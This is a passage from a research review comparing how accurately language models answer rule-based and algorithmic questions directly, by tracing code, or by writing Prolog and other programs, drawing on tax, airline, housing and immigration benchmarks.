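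In the experiment by Tong and colleagues, Pr(C) e_C was 33.08% and Pr(not C) r was 1.61%, which gives the difference of 31.47 points. The programs were right in 48.84% of cases, so e_C was 68% and r was about 3%. Even when the models had a correct program to work from, they gave the wrong answer about two times in three. They almost never gave the right answer when the program was faulty, and in some of the cases where they did, they may have ignored the program and answered from the question.

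Simulation would be more accurate than running the program only if r exceeded Pr(C) e_C / Pr(not C), which is 65% here, or if, with e_C and r unchanged, more than 95% of the programs were incorrect. For a model that traces code more reliably, with an e_C of 5% and an r of 20%, simulation would be more accurate whenever fewer than 80% of the programs were correct.

In *DuET*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found cases where reasoning in text was more accurate than running code. They asked GPT-4 Turbo to predict the correct output for a programming problem from its description and an input. In one condition the model wrote code, which a computer ran, and in the other it wrote pseudocode, an informal outline of the algorithm, and traced it in text. When the code passed every test, running it necessarily gave the right output, while tracing the pseudocode did so 86.7% of the time. When the code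 failed at least one test, running it gave the right output 39.4% of the time, since a faulty program can still work on some inputs, but tracing the pseudocode did so 53.9% of the time. At those rates, tracing pseudocode is more accurate overall if fewer than about 52% of the programs are fully correct. This estimate is rough because it comes from only 76 problems.

On a larger set of 442 problems, the choice of method made little difference. Running the code scored 75.5%, tracing code in text 72.2%, and answering without code 74.2%, each with a vote over ten attempts. The length of the calculation probably explains most of the difference between these results and the 31-point gap. Tracing pseudocode often beat running code when the program executed up to about 100 lines, but fell behind on longer runs. Because the methods failed on different problems, a vote that combined them reached 81.1%.

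### Stronger models

The six main models in the three-route experiment were not the strongest available, and execution's lead looks smaller for stronger models. Tong and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on a subset of 350 problems. It solved 149 in prose, 145 by simulation and 175 by execution. If programs without a readable result count as failures, execution scored 50.0%, which is 7.4 percentage points above prose and 8.6 above simulation. The researchers excluded those programs, which raised the execution score to 54.0%.

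The order of the routes can even reverse between overall accuracy and execution accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6's reported accuracies are 52.7% in prose (174 correct out of 330), 73.4% by simulation (116 out of 158) and 77.5% by execution (107 out of 138). Prose produced the most correct answers, while execution had the smallest share of errors among its answers. The percentages also cover different sets of problems, so they don't show which route is better. Grok Code Fast 1, a model specialized in programming, solved 167 problems in prose, 167 by simulation and 159 by execution, although its reported accuracy was highest for execution.

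*ReMind* (Gao, Peng and Ren, 2025) measures e_C more directly. Five models wrote programs for standard coding problems, and the study kept only the problems that all five had solved. Each model then predicted, with chain of thought, what its own correct program would return. On 152 short problems from HumanEval, success ranged from 55.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 97.4% for OpenAI's o1 with high reasoning effort. On 328 harder problems from LiveCodeBench, o1 was still the best, but its success rate fell to 64.0%.

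A model failed a problem if it got even one of the problem's tests wrong. LiveCodeBench problems had nearly 15 tests each on average, so a model that got 97% of individual predictions right, with independent errors, would score about 64%. Models also did worse on code written by other models than on their own. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded on 85.5% of the HumanEval problems with its own programs but on only 48.7% with programs written by o1 at low effort, although every program was correct.

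A newer test, *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), uses 400 cases in Python and C++. Each program appears with two inputs, one leading to a short run and the other to a longer one. In one program, the same loop runs 5 times with one input and 1,002 times with the other. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort, the best of the seven model settings, predicted the output of 93.0% of the short runs and 77.0% of the longer ones. It correctly gave the values of several variables at a point inside the loop in 65.5% of cases. With minimal reasoning, it predicted the output of 46.2% of the short runs and 32.9% of the longer ones. On 120 questions about a single library routine for network problems, GPT-5.6 Sol's best setting got 6 right, and the other models got none.

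Length alone doesn't explain these errors. In one analysis that controlled for the model, the type of question and the amount of data in memory, doubling the length of a run raised the odds of an error by about 5%, but the estimate was also compatible with no effect. A model doesn't have to follow a loop 1,002 times if it can recognize the algorithm or find a formula for the result. Longer inputs also involve larger numbers and different branches of the program, so the fall from 93.0% to 77.0% reflects several difficulties.

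Results vary widely with the test. In *CodeAlchemy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 got an exact match on 5.6% of 1,050 tasks in 14 programming languages. Training can improve the skill. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) describes CWM, a model that Meta trained on records of running programs, as reliable at predicting Python execution line by line. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* reports an experiment with a smaller version, in which adding such records raised accuracy on a test of short Python functions from 44.6% to 73.9%. The same model's score at repairing real software barely changed, from 18.6% to 18.4%, so tracing a program is evidently a different skill from writing the right one.

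### Familiar symbols with new meanings

A model can also predict a program's output correctly without following the program. La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2025), in *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models*, saw this when they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to trace sorting algorithms. The model wrote much shorter responses for lists of 40 numbers than for shorter lists, yet its answers were accurate. It had apparently stopped tracing the algorithm and just sorted the numbers directly.

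The shortcut fails when a program resembles a well-known one but does something else. La Malfa and colleagues took five standard algorithms and altered each slightly, without making it longer or more complex. For example, they changed what a Fibonacci function returns so that it computed the less common Padovan sequence. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B were accurate on the originals and much less so on the variants. Telling the models to simulate every step helped only a little.

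In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models a small C-like language with a full set of formal rules for executing it, and asked for the final values of a program's variables. In one version, the rules swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that `+` meant subtraction and `<` meant "greater than". In another, rare symbols from the Caucasian Albanian script replaced the usual operators and keywords. Most of the models could read the notation, scoring close to 100% when matching individual rules to English descriptions.

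The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for three of the strongest models. People wrote the short programs (median 19 lines), and a program generator produced the long ones (median 794 lines).

| | Standard rules | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, short programs | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini, short programs | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, short programs | 100 | 97 | 94 |
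| GPT-5-mini, long programs | 51 | 14 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, long programs | 69 | 26 | 49 |

For o3-mini and GPT-5-mini, a familiar symbol with a new meaning was harder than a symbol they had almost never encountered, which suggests that they kept reverting to the usual meaning. Gemini 2.5 Pro largely avoided this problem on short programs, so it isn't inherent in language models, but Gemini's score fell by 43 points on long programs. Chain of thought didn't prevent the problem in models without special training in reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, scored 75% under the standard rules and 3% under the swapped ones.

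*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, gave open models an easier task. The models only had to say whether a program was valid and, if not, which rule it broke. Swapping the meanings of symbols still lowered the three best models' scores by about 20 points on the short programs. Much of that drop may come from one kind of error. A sixth of the programs divided by zero, and this was the only one of the five planted errors whose symbol changed meaning under the swap. A model that read the new division sign as multiplication would miss these errors and lose about 17 points. New symbols usually lowered scores more than swapped ones, probably because they also replaced the keywords that two of the other errors depended on. A tendency to fall back on familiar meanings therefore explains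 only part of the models' difficulty.

Statutes redefine everyday words too. Under Ann's tax code, Cara is not a dependant even if she lives at home and Ann pays for everything. A model reasoning in text may start using the ordinary meaning of the word. The Prolog engine can't, because it applies only the rule written for `dependant`. In the experiments with altered languages, researchers had already built interpreters that followed the new rules. A model translating a statute has to write the definition itself, and if it writes the ordinary meaning, the engine will apply the wrong definition every time.

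The three-route experiment doesn't test this difficulty. Its problems are algorithmic and state everything the model needs, so the model never has to find an exception in pages of tax law. The 31-point difference measures what an interpreter adds once a program exists, not how often that program is correct. For statutes, errors in the program can limit accuracy more. In the experiment by Jurayj and colleagues, Pr(C) was only 0.39 when GPT-4.1 had to encode both the rules and the facts of the SARA tax cases.

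## Translating rules and facts together

In whole-program translation without exemplars, the model has to find the relevant provisions, interpret them, extract the facts and put everything into code that runs.

### From statute to answer

One of the tax cases in *DeonticBench* concerns Alice, whose husband Harold died in February 2016. She still maintains the house where she lives with their son, who was born in 2000. In 2017 she had a gross income of $236,422, took the standard deduction and paid six farm workers $5,012 each. The question is how much tax she has to pay for that year.

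The model receives the statutes, the case and the question in plain text and is told to write a Prolog program that computes the answer. The statutes are about 6,100 tokens long, while the reference programs for these cases average about 950, so the model has to leave out most of the text. Choosing what to include is a legal judgment, and the Prolog engine can't detect a provision that the model overlooked.

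Alice was a widow in 2017, but the statute lets a surviving spouse use the joint-return rates for two years after the year of the death. To qualify, she must not have remarried, must maintain the home of a dependent child, and must have been able to file jointly with Harold for the year he died. The program needs both a rule that contains these conditions and facts that satisfy them. The case doesn't mention remarriage, so the model has to infer that Alice stayed unmarried and add that as a fact.

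The engine then does the arithmetic. The answer key implies deductions and exemptions of $10,000, which leave a taxable income of $226,422:

income tax = 35,928.50 + 0.36 × (226,422 − 140,000) = 67,040.42

tax on the workers' wages = 0.06 × 6 × 5,012 = 1,804.32

The total is $68,844.74, and the answer key gives $68,844.

A forgotten fact can stop the program or make its answer wrong. If the rule requires `not_remarried` and no line of the program defines it, the engine stops with an error. If the model lists the wages of only five workers, the program runs but the tax comes out about $301 too low. The model chooses all the names in the program, so they can't clash with someone else's, as they can when it translates only the facts, but it has to use them consistently.

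Finally, a script runs the program under a time limit and reads what it prints. The case counts as an abstention if there is no usable result. For the yes/no tax cases, the *DeonticBench* prompt suggests ending the program with code that prints "Entailment" if the engine can prove the claim and "Contradiction" if it can't. A missing fact can therefore lead to "Contradiction" for a true claim, rather than an abstention.

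Early reasoning models were already much better at translating rules and facts together than the chat models before them. Kant's *Breakthroughs in LLM Reasoning Show a Path Forward for Neuro-symbolic Legal AI* describes a 2024 trial in which GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview each encoded a simplified hospital insurance policy in Prolog, then encoded nine claims as queries. O1-preview's programs decided about 83% of the claims correctly and GPT-4o's about 27%. Four of GPT-4o's policy programs did not run, and those that ran were right 44% of the time. One sentence of the policy required a medical visit within six months and written confirmation of it within seven. O1-preview encoded both deadlines, as 183 and 213 days, but GPT-4o left out the confirmation. Kant did not test whether a reasoning model could decide the claims just as well without a program.

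### Tax cases answered both ways

Jurayj and colleagues made that comparison on SARA's 100 numeric cases. Each model received the same statutes, facts and question twice, once with a request for the amount and once with a request for a program. The table shows the five largest or strongest of the nine models. The first four result columns give numbers of cases.

| | Direct, correct | Program, correct | Program, wrong | Program, no usable answer | Execution rate | Execution accuracy |
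|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 56 | 75 | 15 | 10 | 90% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 76 | 53 | 13 | 34 | 66% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 | 38 | 10 | 52 | 48% | 79% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 | 39 | 31 | 30 | 70% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22 | 11 | 43 | 46 | 54% | 20% |

Of the nine models, only o3 did better with programs. GPT-4.1's loss of 9 cases could be due to chance, but o3's gain of 19 and GPT-5's loss of 23 probably aren't.

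GPT-5's programs were nearly as accurate as o3's when they ran, but a third of them gave no usable answer. If 90% had run, with the same execution accuracy, GPT-5 would have solved about 72 cases, close to the 76 it solved directly. By the same calculation, DeepSeek-R1 would have solved 71 instead of 38. So both models lost cases mainly because their programs crashed, ran too long or printed the wrong thing. These estimates are somewhat generous, because the failed programs may have been for the more complicated cases. A higher execution rate would have helped GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 much less, since many of their programs that ran misstated the law or the facts.

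O3 gained partly because its direct answers were weak. It solved 56 cases in text, far fewer than GPT-5 or R1, and 75 with programs, about as many as the other two solved in text. No model got more than 76 cases right by either method. The experiment therefore shows that a program can make up for a model's poor calculation in text, but not that programs can outperform the best direct answers.

The models gave fewer wrong amounts when they wrote programs. GPT-5 gave 13 wrong amounts with programs and 24 without, R1 gave 10 and 26, and o3 gave 15 and 44. How much this matters depends on how harmful an error is compared with an unanswered case.

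Smaller models could hardly write whole programs. A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, trained on R1's reasoning, solved 38 cases by answering directly but only 1 by writing a program, and 97 of its programs gave no usable answer. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same training solved 43 cases directly and 2 with programs. Both models could often work out the tax, so they evidently struggled to write a long, working Prolog program.

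### Five kinds of questions

SARA's numeric cases are only one kind of rule-based question, and the two methods might compare differently on others. *DeonticBench* allows a wider comparison. "Deontic" reasoning is about what rules oblige, permit or forbid. The benchmark's 6,232 tasks are SARA's 376 tax cases, 300 airline baggage cases, 242 immigration appeals and 5,314 yes/no questions about state housing law. Each comes with the correct answer and a reference program in Prolog.

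The housing questions contain almost no facts to translate. One gives two sections of Michigan law and asks whether municipal courts are the first to hear eviction cases. The reference program records as a fact that a statute gives municipal courts jurisdiction over these cases, and the engine looks up that fact. Whoever writes the fact into the program has already answered the question, so the engine contributes very little.

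The immigration appeals come from published decisions of an appeals office in the US immigration service. The researchers chose 121 successful and 121 dismissed appeals, had GPT-5-mini extract an account of the facts from each decision, and revised the accounts by hand. Many of these appeals require weighing factors. In one, someone posted a bond promising to produce a foreign national on request, failed to do so, and argued that a hearing notice was defective. The law lists factors such as good faith and the extent of the violation, and the reference program includes a rule that the defective notice is not a defence. Here too, the translator makes the decisive judgment, and the engine only combines it with the other judgments.

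For amounts, the measure is accuracy, with a tolerance of one dollar. For yes/no questions and appeals, it is macro-F1. For each of the two possible answers, let TP be the number of cases in which the model correctly gave that answer, FP the number in which it gave it wrongly, and FN the number in which it should have given it but didn't. Then:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, multiplied by 100. If both answers are equally common, tossing a coin scores about 50, and always answering "yes" scores about 33.

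### Results on the hard cases

*DeonticBench* reports its main results on small subsets of hard cases. The next table averages the published scores of eight general-purpose models. Here too, the models wrote their programs without exemplars. The first two rows show accuracy in per cent, and the other three show macro-F1.

| | Hard cases | Direct | Program | Models that did better with programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
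| Tax amounts | 35 | 25 | 21 | 4 of 8 |
| Airline costs | 80 | 18 | 9 | 1 of 8 |
| Tax, yes/no | 30 | 54 | 31 | 1 of 8 |
| Immigration appeals | 28 | 49 | 50 | 2 of 8 |
| Housing law | 78 | 24 | 42 | 8 of 8 |

Whether programs helped with tax amounts depended on the model, which the averages don't show. Programs helped o3 (44.4% against 33.5% for direct answers) and GPT-5.1 (44.0% against 15.9%), but hurt Claude Sonnet 4.5 (21.9% against 41.2%), Qwen3-235B (8.7% against 32.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.9% against 30.5%).

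Each of these 35 cases is worth almost three points, so the 95% intervals are wide. The researchers calculated them by repeatedly drawing sets of cases from the subset and picking one of the model's several answers to each case at random. For o3, the interval is about 29 to 60 with programs and 20 to 49 without, so its higher score with programs could be due to chance. Gemini's intervals, 0 to 6 with programs and 17 to 46 without, don't overlap.

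On airline costs, an unstated convention about free bags hurts both methods. In one case, Linda flies business class on a $186 ticket with four checked bags, two of them free. The reference program tries every pair of free bags and returns the lowest total, $1,166. A program that makes the first two checked bags free would return $1,236, because a 54-pound bag then incurs a $100 surcharge instead of $30. O3 scored 18.5% with programs it wrote from the policy alone and 90.8% once it had examples, so examples could probably supply much of what it lacked.

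Programs scored higher than direct answers on the housing questions, but no model scored above 46 with them, and a coin toss would do about as well. These questions average 588 tokens of statute, compared with 2,219 in the whole set, so length is not what makes them hard. In the immigration appeals, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 7.2 when answering directly, which is so far below chance that the scoring script probably failed to parse most of its answers. Without Claude, the average is 55 for direct answers and 48 for programs.

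Direct answers also did better for four of the five models in an experiment on contracts. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) asked the models whether a clause in a confidentiality agreement entails a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Each model classified the pairs directly in one condition and, in another, translated them into first-order logic so that the Z3 solver could check whether the clause could be true while the statement was false. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more accurate with the solver, at 74.5% compared with 63.1%. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 68.4% to 45.3%, and the other three also lost accuracy. The researchers had relabelled the examples according to strict logic, which should have favoured the solver. But a clause often supports a statement only with an unstated assumption, and if the translation omits that assumption, Z3 finds no entailment.

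All five models scored higher when they judged the translated formulas themselves than when Z3 judged them, with Claude reaching 83.0%. On algorithmic problems, by contrast, execution had a large advantage. The result fits the idea that a model can sometimes recover the right answer from a faulty translation, but it also means that the models' answers didn't always follow from the formulas.

Models trained specifically for programming didn't consistently do better by writing programs on *DeonticBench* either. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 45.8% on tax amounts with programs and 29.5% without, but on airline costs it scored 25.6% with programs and 47.0% without. Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model for code, solved 4.3% of the tax amounts with programs and 24.9% directly. Having models reason more about the tax amounts didn't consistently raise accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

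### How the choice of cases affects the comparison

To find hard cases, the researchers had o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each write two programs for every task. A task became a candidate if at least one of the six programs failed. People then removed noisy or ambiguous candidates, and the researchers kept some of the rest for evaluation and returned the others to the training data. They did not select tasks by whether direct answers failed.

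Dropping the cases that programs solve can turn a tie into a defeat for programs. Suppose each method solves 60 of 100 cases: both solve 40, programs alone solve 20, text alone solves 20, and neither solves the last 20. If every case that programs solve is dropped, 40 remain, of which text solves 20 and programs solve none. The real filter is much milder, because programs may fail once and succeed the next time. Even if each program has a 90% chance of being right, the chance of at least one failure in six is 47% (1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47). But the filter still removes the cases on which programs are most reliable.

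Scores on the full tax set suggest that the effect is real but modest. With programs, O3 solved 75% of all 100 cases in the experiment by Jurayj and colleagues and 44.4% of the hard ones in *DeonticBench*, a fall of 31 points. Its direct score fell by 22 points. GPT-4.1's score fell by 32 points with programs and 29 points when it answered directly. Scores with programs fell more, as one would expect from the selection, but most of the decline was common to both methods, so these cases are also harder in general.

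An earlier step worked in the opposite direction. O3, a strong model, wrote the reference programs. If its first attempt at a task failed, it saw the error messages and tried again, and the researchers discarded the task if the second attempt still didn't produce the known answer. That may be why only 5,314 of the 6,853 original housing questions remain.

Scoring also affects the results, because *DeonticBench* counts every abstention as wrong. A crashed program scores zero on a yes/no question, while a random guess would be right half the time. Together with the selection of cases, this helps explain how GPT-5.2's programs could score 16.0 on the yes/no tax questions, far worse than guessing. Programs would score better if the model answered directly whenever its program failed. If GPT-5 had done this for the 34 SARA cases where its program gave no usable answer, and got 76% of them right,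 its total would have risen from 53 to about 79, slightly above its score for direct answers.

### Direct scores that change between studies

Using programs raised GPT-5.1's score on tax amounts from 15.9% to 44.0%, the largest gain on that set. But the direct score is hard to reconcile with Kordjamshidi and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.1 answered 82.3% of SARA's numeric cases correctly without a program, or about 18 errors per 100 cases. Even if all 18 were among the 35 hard cases, the model would get about half of those right. The choice of cases therefore can't explain a score of 15.9%, so the model must have run under different conditions, perhaps with less reasoning.

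Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) retested the same hard cases in *DAR* and reported 54.3% for GPT-5.1's direct answers. Compared with that figure, programs score 10 points lower instead of 28 points higher. On airline costs, GPT-5.1's direct score rose from 28.4% to 86.3%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 29.9% to 2.5%. The researchers had set both models' reasoning effort to none, which could explain the fall but hardly the 58-point rise. With swings this large, a reliable comparison between methods requires careful testing of direct answers.

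*DAR* mainly studies an arrangement between the two methods. The statute is in a file, which the model searches with ordinary command-line tools. The model reads the passages it needs and may run Python for calculations, but it doesn't have to write one program that contains everything. In the better of two main software setups, GPT-5.2's score on tax amounts rose from 30% to 60% and GPT-5.1's from 54% to 69%. Several open models got worse, partly because a ten-minute limit ended a quarter of the open models' attempts in that setup. Qwen3.5-35B, for example, fell from 34% to 11%, but the largest model in the same family, Qwen3.5-397B, rose from 53% to 77%.

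### Writing the rules once for many cases

In these experiments, a model encodes the law again for every case. It could instead translate the rules once and reuse them. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, tried this with American tax forms and their official instructions. The model wrote a function for each form cell that requires a calculation. The finished code was more than 10,000 lines of Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. The taxpayer's details came as structured inputs, so nobody had to extract them from a story.

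For tax year 2025, GPT-6 completed 38% of returns correctly when it answered directly, 66% when it could also search the web, and 95% with code it had written in a single pass. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 40%, 64% and 52.5%, so it did better with web search than with its own code. A return counted as correct only if every cell matched. The gains from web search suggest that many direct answers failed because the model lacked information rather than because it made arithmetic errors. The percentages are consistent with about 50 returns for the direct answers and 40 for the programs, so the two methods may not have been tested on the same returns.

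When all cases share one translation of the rules, an error in it affects every case that uses the faulty rule. In the rules for 2024, GPT-5.5 got the formula for the refund line wrong when it used the system's repair procedure, so every return with a refund failed. It completed only 35.3% of returns correctly, although 91.4% of its individual cells were right. One correction to the shared code fixes such an error for every return, whereas a model that writes a new program for each taxpayer may get the same line right in one case and wrong in the next.

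*Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* describes a similar division for airline and tax rules. Claude Opus 4.7 translated the rules once, and smaller models extracted the facts of each case. On RuleArena's airline cases, three of the four smaller models then scored between 94% and 100%, while the best score from answering directly was 38%. The encoded rules included an instruction to choose the cheapest assignment of free bags, a convention that the benchmark's text leaves out. On income tax, all four models, which ranged from 8 billion to 120 billion parameters, scored exactly 31%. This suggests that the translated rules had gaps, which better fact extraction could not fix.

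## Worked examples and ready-made rules

In the whole-program experiments described so far, the model had only the statute and the case. Researchers can also give it exemplars, reference rules or both. With both, models that could hardly write a working tax program without them have solved most of the same cases. Exemplars alone, however, made several strong models worse at tax cases.

### What an exemplar can supply

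An exemplar shows the model the expected names, how to print the result, and how to express facts, for example whether to give a child's age or date of birth. If the exemplar also contains rules, the model can copy its method, such as subtracting the allowances before applying the tax rates.

Expressing the facts takes more than the right names. In SARA's style, where each relationship or event has its own name, the statement that Ben is Ann's son becomes:

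```
son_(ben_and_ann).
agent_(ben_and_ann, ben).
patient_(ben_and_ann, ann).
```

The child is the agent and the parent is the patient. If the model swaps them, the program still runs but treats Ann as Ben's son. Other conventions are just as hard to guess. A marriage has two agents and no patient. The house where someone lives is the patient of a residence, although a separate predicate exists for locations. A statement that Alice takes the standard deduction needs no fact, because the rules apply that deduction by default.

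Sometimes an exemplar helps only with the format of the answer. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that common scoring scripts for the GSM8K school arithmetic problems take the last number in a response as the answer. Models without exemplars often put their answer in a box, so the script could pick up the wrong number. Once the researchers corrected the script, zero-shot prompts scored highest. Under the old script, exemplars helped even when the researchers replaced every question and solution with "xxx" and kept only the closing phrase that introduces the answer. Exemplars improved the reasoning itself only in weaker or older models, such as Llama 2 7B. Neither *DeonticBench* nor Jurayj and colleagues report blanking out parts of their exemplar programs in this way, so their results don't show how much format, names and method each contributed.

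### Exemplars without reference rules

In *DeonticBench*, the exemplars are complete programs for other cases, and the model still has to write all the rules for the new one. The researchers had o3 write programs for some cases in each field. Experts then checked in a sample that each program covered every relevant condition, kept to the facts without giving away the answer, ran without errors and produced the right result. The researchers chose a small set of the accepted programs as exemplars, with different outcomes and common edge cases.

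The table shows the eight general-purpose models' average scores on the hard cases with exemplars, and the change from their scores without exemplars. The first two rows show accuracy in per cent, and the others show macro-F1.

| | With exemplars | Change | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax amounts | 15.4 | −5.1 | 2 of 8 |
| Airline costs | 55.3 | +46.1 | 8 of 8 |
| Tax, yes/no | 35.2 | +4.0 | 4 of 8 |
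| Immigration appeals | 44.9 | −4.8 | 2 of 8 |
| Housing law | 42.4 | +0.8 | 4 of 8 |

Only the airline result is clear. O3 rose from 18.5% to 90.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 5.7% to 85.8%, and the programming model GPT-5.2-Codex from 25.6% to 95.5%.

Every airline case follows much the same procedure. The program looks up the fees for the route and cabin, applies the larger of the overweight and oversize fees to each bag, decides which bags travel free and adds the ticket price. An exemplar written like the reference program for Linda's case would include the free-bag convention that the policy leaves out and the code for applying it, so the model would need only the new bags and fees.

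Format probably explains little of the airline gain. *DeonticBench* classifies the errors in cases that o3, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 failed on every attempt. Without exemplars, only 7% of the airline errors were programming bugs, while 75% were numerical, a category that includes choosing the wrong free bags.

A worked example helps models calculate airline fees even when they write no program. *RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024), the source of the airline cases, gave models one solved problem of the easiest kind and had them answer in text. Accuracy rose from 21% to 46% for o1-preview on the hardest airline problems, and from 2% to 32% for GPT-4o on the easiest. The share of relevant rules that GPT-4o applied rose from 62% to 89%, but of the rules it applied, the share it got right rose only from 86% to 92%, so the example mainly helped it notice rules. Models often missed the rule that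 a bag incurs the higher of the oversize and overweight fees, not both. One model charged $230 for a 98-pound bag by adding fees of $200 and $30, when the correct charge was $200.

The example helped less on tax problems. GPT-4o improved from 42% to 57% on the easiest ones, but stayed at 7% on the middle level and at zero on the hardest. O1-preview fell from 72% to 68% on the easiest. On the hardest basketball problems, where many rules resemble each other, Llama 3.1 405B applied more of the relevant rules with an example, but its accuracy fell from 28% to 10%.

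These results fit the idea that an example helps most when one procedure covers every case. They don't prove it, because the domains differ in other ways, including the number of rules. They also make the airline comparison in *DeonticBench* harder to interpret, because it provided exemplars only when models wrote programs. All eight models scored higher with programs and exemplars than with direct answers, but they might also have learned the free-bag convention from an exemplar when answering directly.

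### Why exemplars might hurt on tax

On tax amounts, exemplars lowered o3's score from 44.4% to 15.2% and GPT-5.2-Codex's from 45.8% to 26.6%. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each lost about 11 points, while GPT-4.1 rose from 6.7% to 23.7%. With only 35 cases, most of these changes are uncertain. The 95% intervals with and without exemplars overlap for all of these models except o3, and o3's almost touch.

A possible reason is that tax cases draw on different parts of the statute. The program for Alice, the widow with six farm workers, contains rules about surviving spouses and agricultural wages, so it would be a poor model for a case about a divorced parent with itemized deductions. If o3 followed such a program closely, it might leave out provisions that it would have found by starting from the statute. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the error analysis gives it little support. If it were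 correct, wrong rules should account for a larger share of the errors with exemplars, but on tax amounts that share was 31% with exemplars and 35% without. This comparison is weak, however, because the two figures cover different sets of failures.

The choice of cases could also have lowered the scores, because the researchers looked for cases on which generated programs failed. *DeonticBench* does not specify whether the models had exemplars when they wrote those programs. If they did, the hard set would contain too many cases on which programs with exemplars fail. The choice of cases is unlikely to fully explain the low scores, because the airline cases went through the same filter and models did very well on them with exemplars.

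Reasoning models may also use exemplars differently. Among the OpenAI models, GPT-4.1, a chat model, did better with exemplars, while the reasoning models did worse. But Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B, which also lack extended reasoning, did not improve.

### Reference rules with retrieved cases

In the facts-only experiment by Jurayj and colleagues, the Prolog engine loaded SARA's hand-written statutes, and the model wrote only the facts, guided by five similar cases and their translations. These exemplars did not have to supply a method, because the rules were already written. They all used the vocabulary that the rules required, whichever provisions they involved.

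The next table shows the results on the 100 numeric cases, with each chat model just before its reasoning counterpart. OpenAI has not confirmed that GPT-4.1 and o3 share a base model, but the researchers paired them because of their launch dates and identical prices.

| | Correct | Wrong | No usable answer | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87 | 8 | 5 | 92% |
| o3 | 81 | 13 | 6 | 86% |
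| DeepSeek-V3 | 78 | 18 | 4 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40 | 16 | 44 | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 | 27 | 3 | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, R1-trained | 29 | 57 | 14 | 34% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 42 | 38 | 20 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, R1-trained | 47 | 33 | 20 | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 9 | 5 | 91% |

With this help, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, o3 and DeepSeek-V3 each solved more than 76 cases, the best score any model had reached without it. The models that had struggled to write the rules themselves improved most. Llama 3.3 70B went from 1 correct program to 70, and DeepSeek-V3 from 11 to 78, while o3, which had already solved 75, gained only 6.

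The exemplars and reference rules together produced these gains. The researchers did not test randomly chosen exemplars, so the value of ranking cases by logical structure is unknown. They compare the retrieved cases to persuasive precedents, which help a court see how others have applied a term but do not bind the court. The comparison is loose because a translated case mainly shows how to write facts for existing rules.

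### Reference rules with written instructions

Kordjamshidi and colleagues also used SARA's hand-written rules, but they explained the vocabulary in instructions instead of showing similar cases. The prompt lists the predicates, gives conventions such as the order of parent and child, and includes supporting Prolog code. It also names the legal conclusions that the rules derive, so the model doesn't assert them as facts. Short snippets illustrate some points, but the published prompt contains no complete worked case.

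On the original numeric cases, GPT-4o scored 10.42% when answering directly and 82.3% when it translated the facts into Prolog. All twelve models did better with Prolog, although GPT-5.1 improved only from 82.29% to 83.33%, or about one case. The choice of model mattered much less once the rules were in place, with Prolog scores ranging from 71.9% to 87.5% and direct scores from 8.3% to 82.29%.

Comparing the two studies gives a rough idea of what the retrieved cases added. GPT-4.1 scored 87% with retrieved cases and 81.3% with written instructions, while GPT-5 scored 86% and 83.3%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. GPT-4.1 solved only 39 of the 100 cases when it also had to write the rules, so it could apparently achieve most of its improvement with just the rules and a clear account of their vocabulary, without a complete worked case. But the prompts differed in other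 ways, and a firm answer would require testing rules and worked examples separately on the same cases.

On SARA's yes/no cases, direct answering was still more accurate than Prolog for every model, by 1.5 to 12 percentage points. The whole lead comes from the 172 cases that require no calculation, where accuracy averaged over the twelve models was 89% for direct answers and 79% with Prolog. On the 100 cases that require a calculation, average accuracy was 93% for direct answers and 94% with Prolog.

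The Prolog scores on the 172 cases are similar, from 76% to 81%, even though the models range from GPT-4o to Gemini 3 Pro. This suggests a shared obstacle, which may be that some of these cases state legal conclusions, such as that Alice is entitled to an exemption under section 151(b). The model must then write the conclusion as a fact, with exactly the arguments that the rules require, although its instructions are generally not to assert conclusions. If the fact doesn't match the rules, the engine can't prove the claim and rejects it.

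Errors of this kind would occur on true claims. If half the claims are true and the programs correctly reject all the false ones, an overall accuracy of 79% means they accept only 58% of the true ones. Kordjamshidi and colleagues don't report the two kinds of claim separately, so this is a guess. A model answering directly can take the stated conclusion as given.

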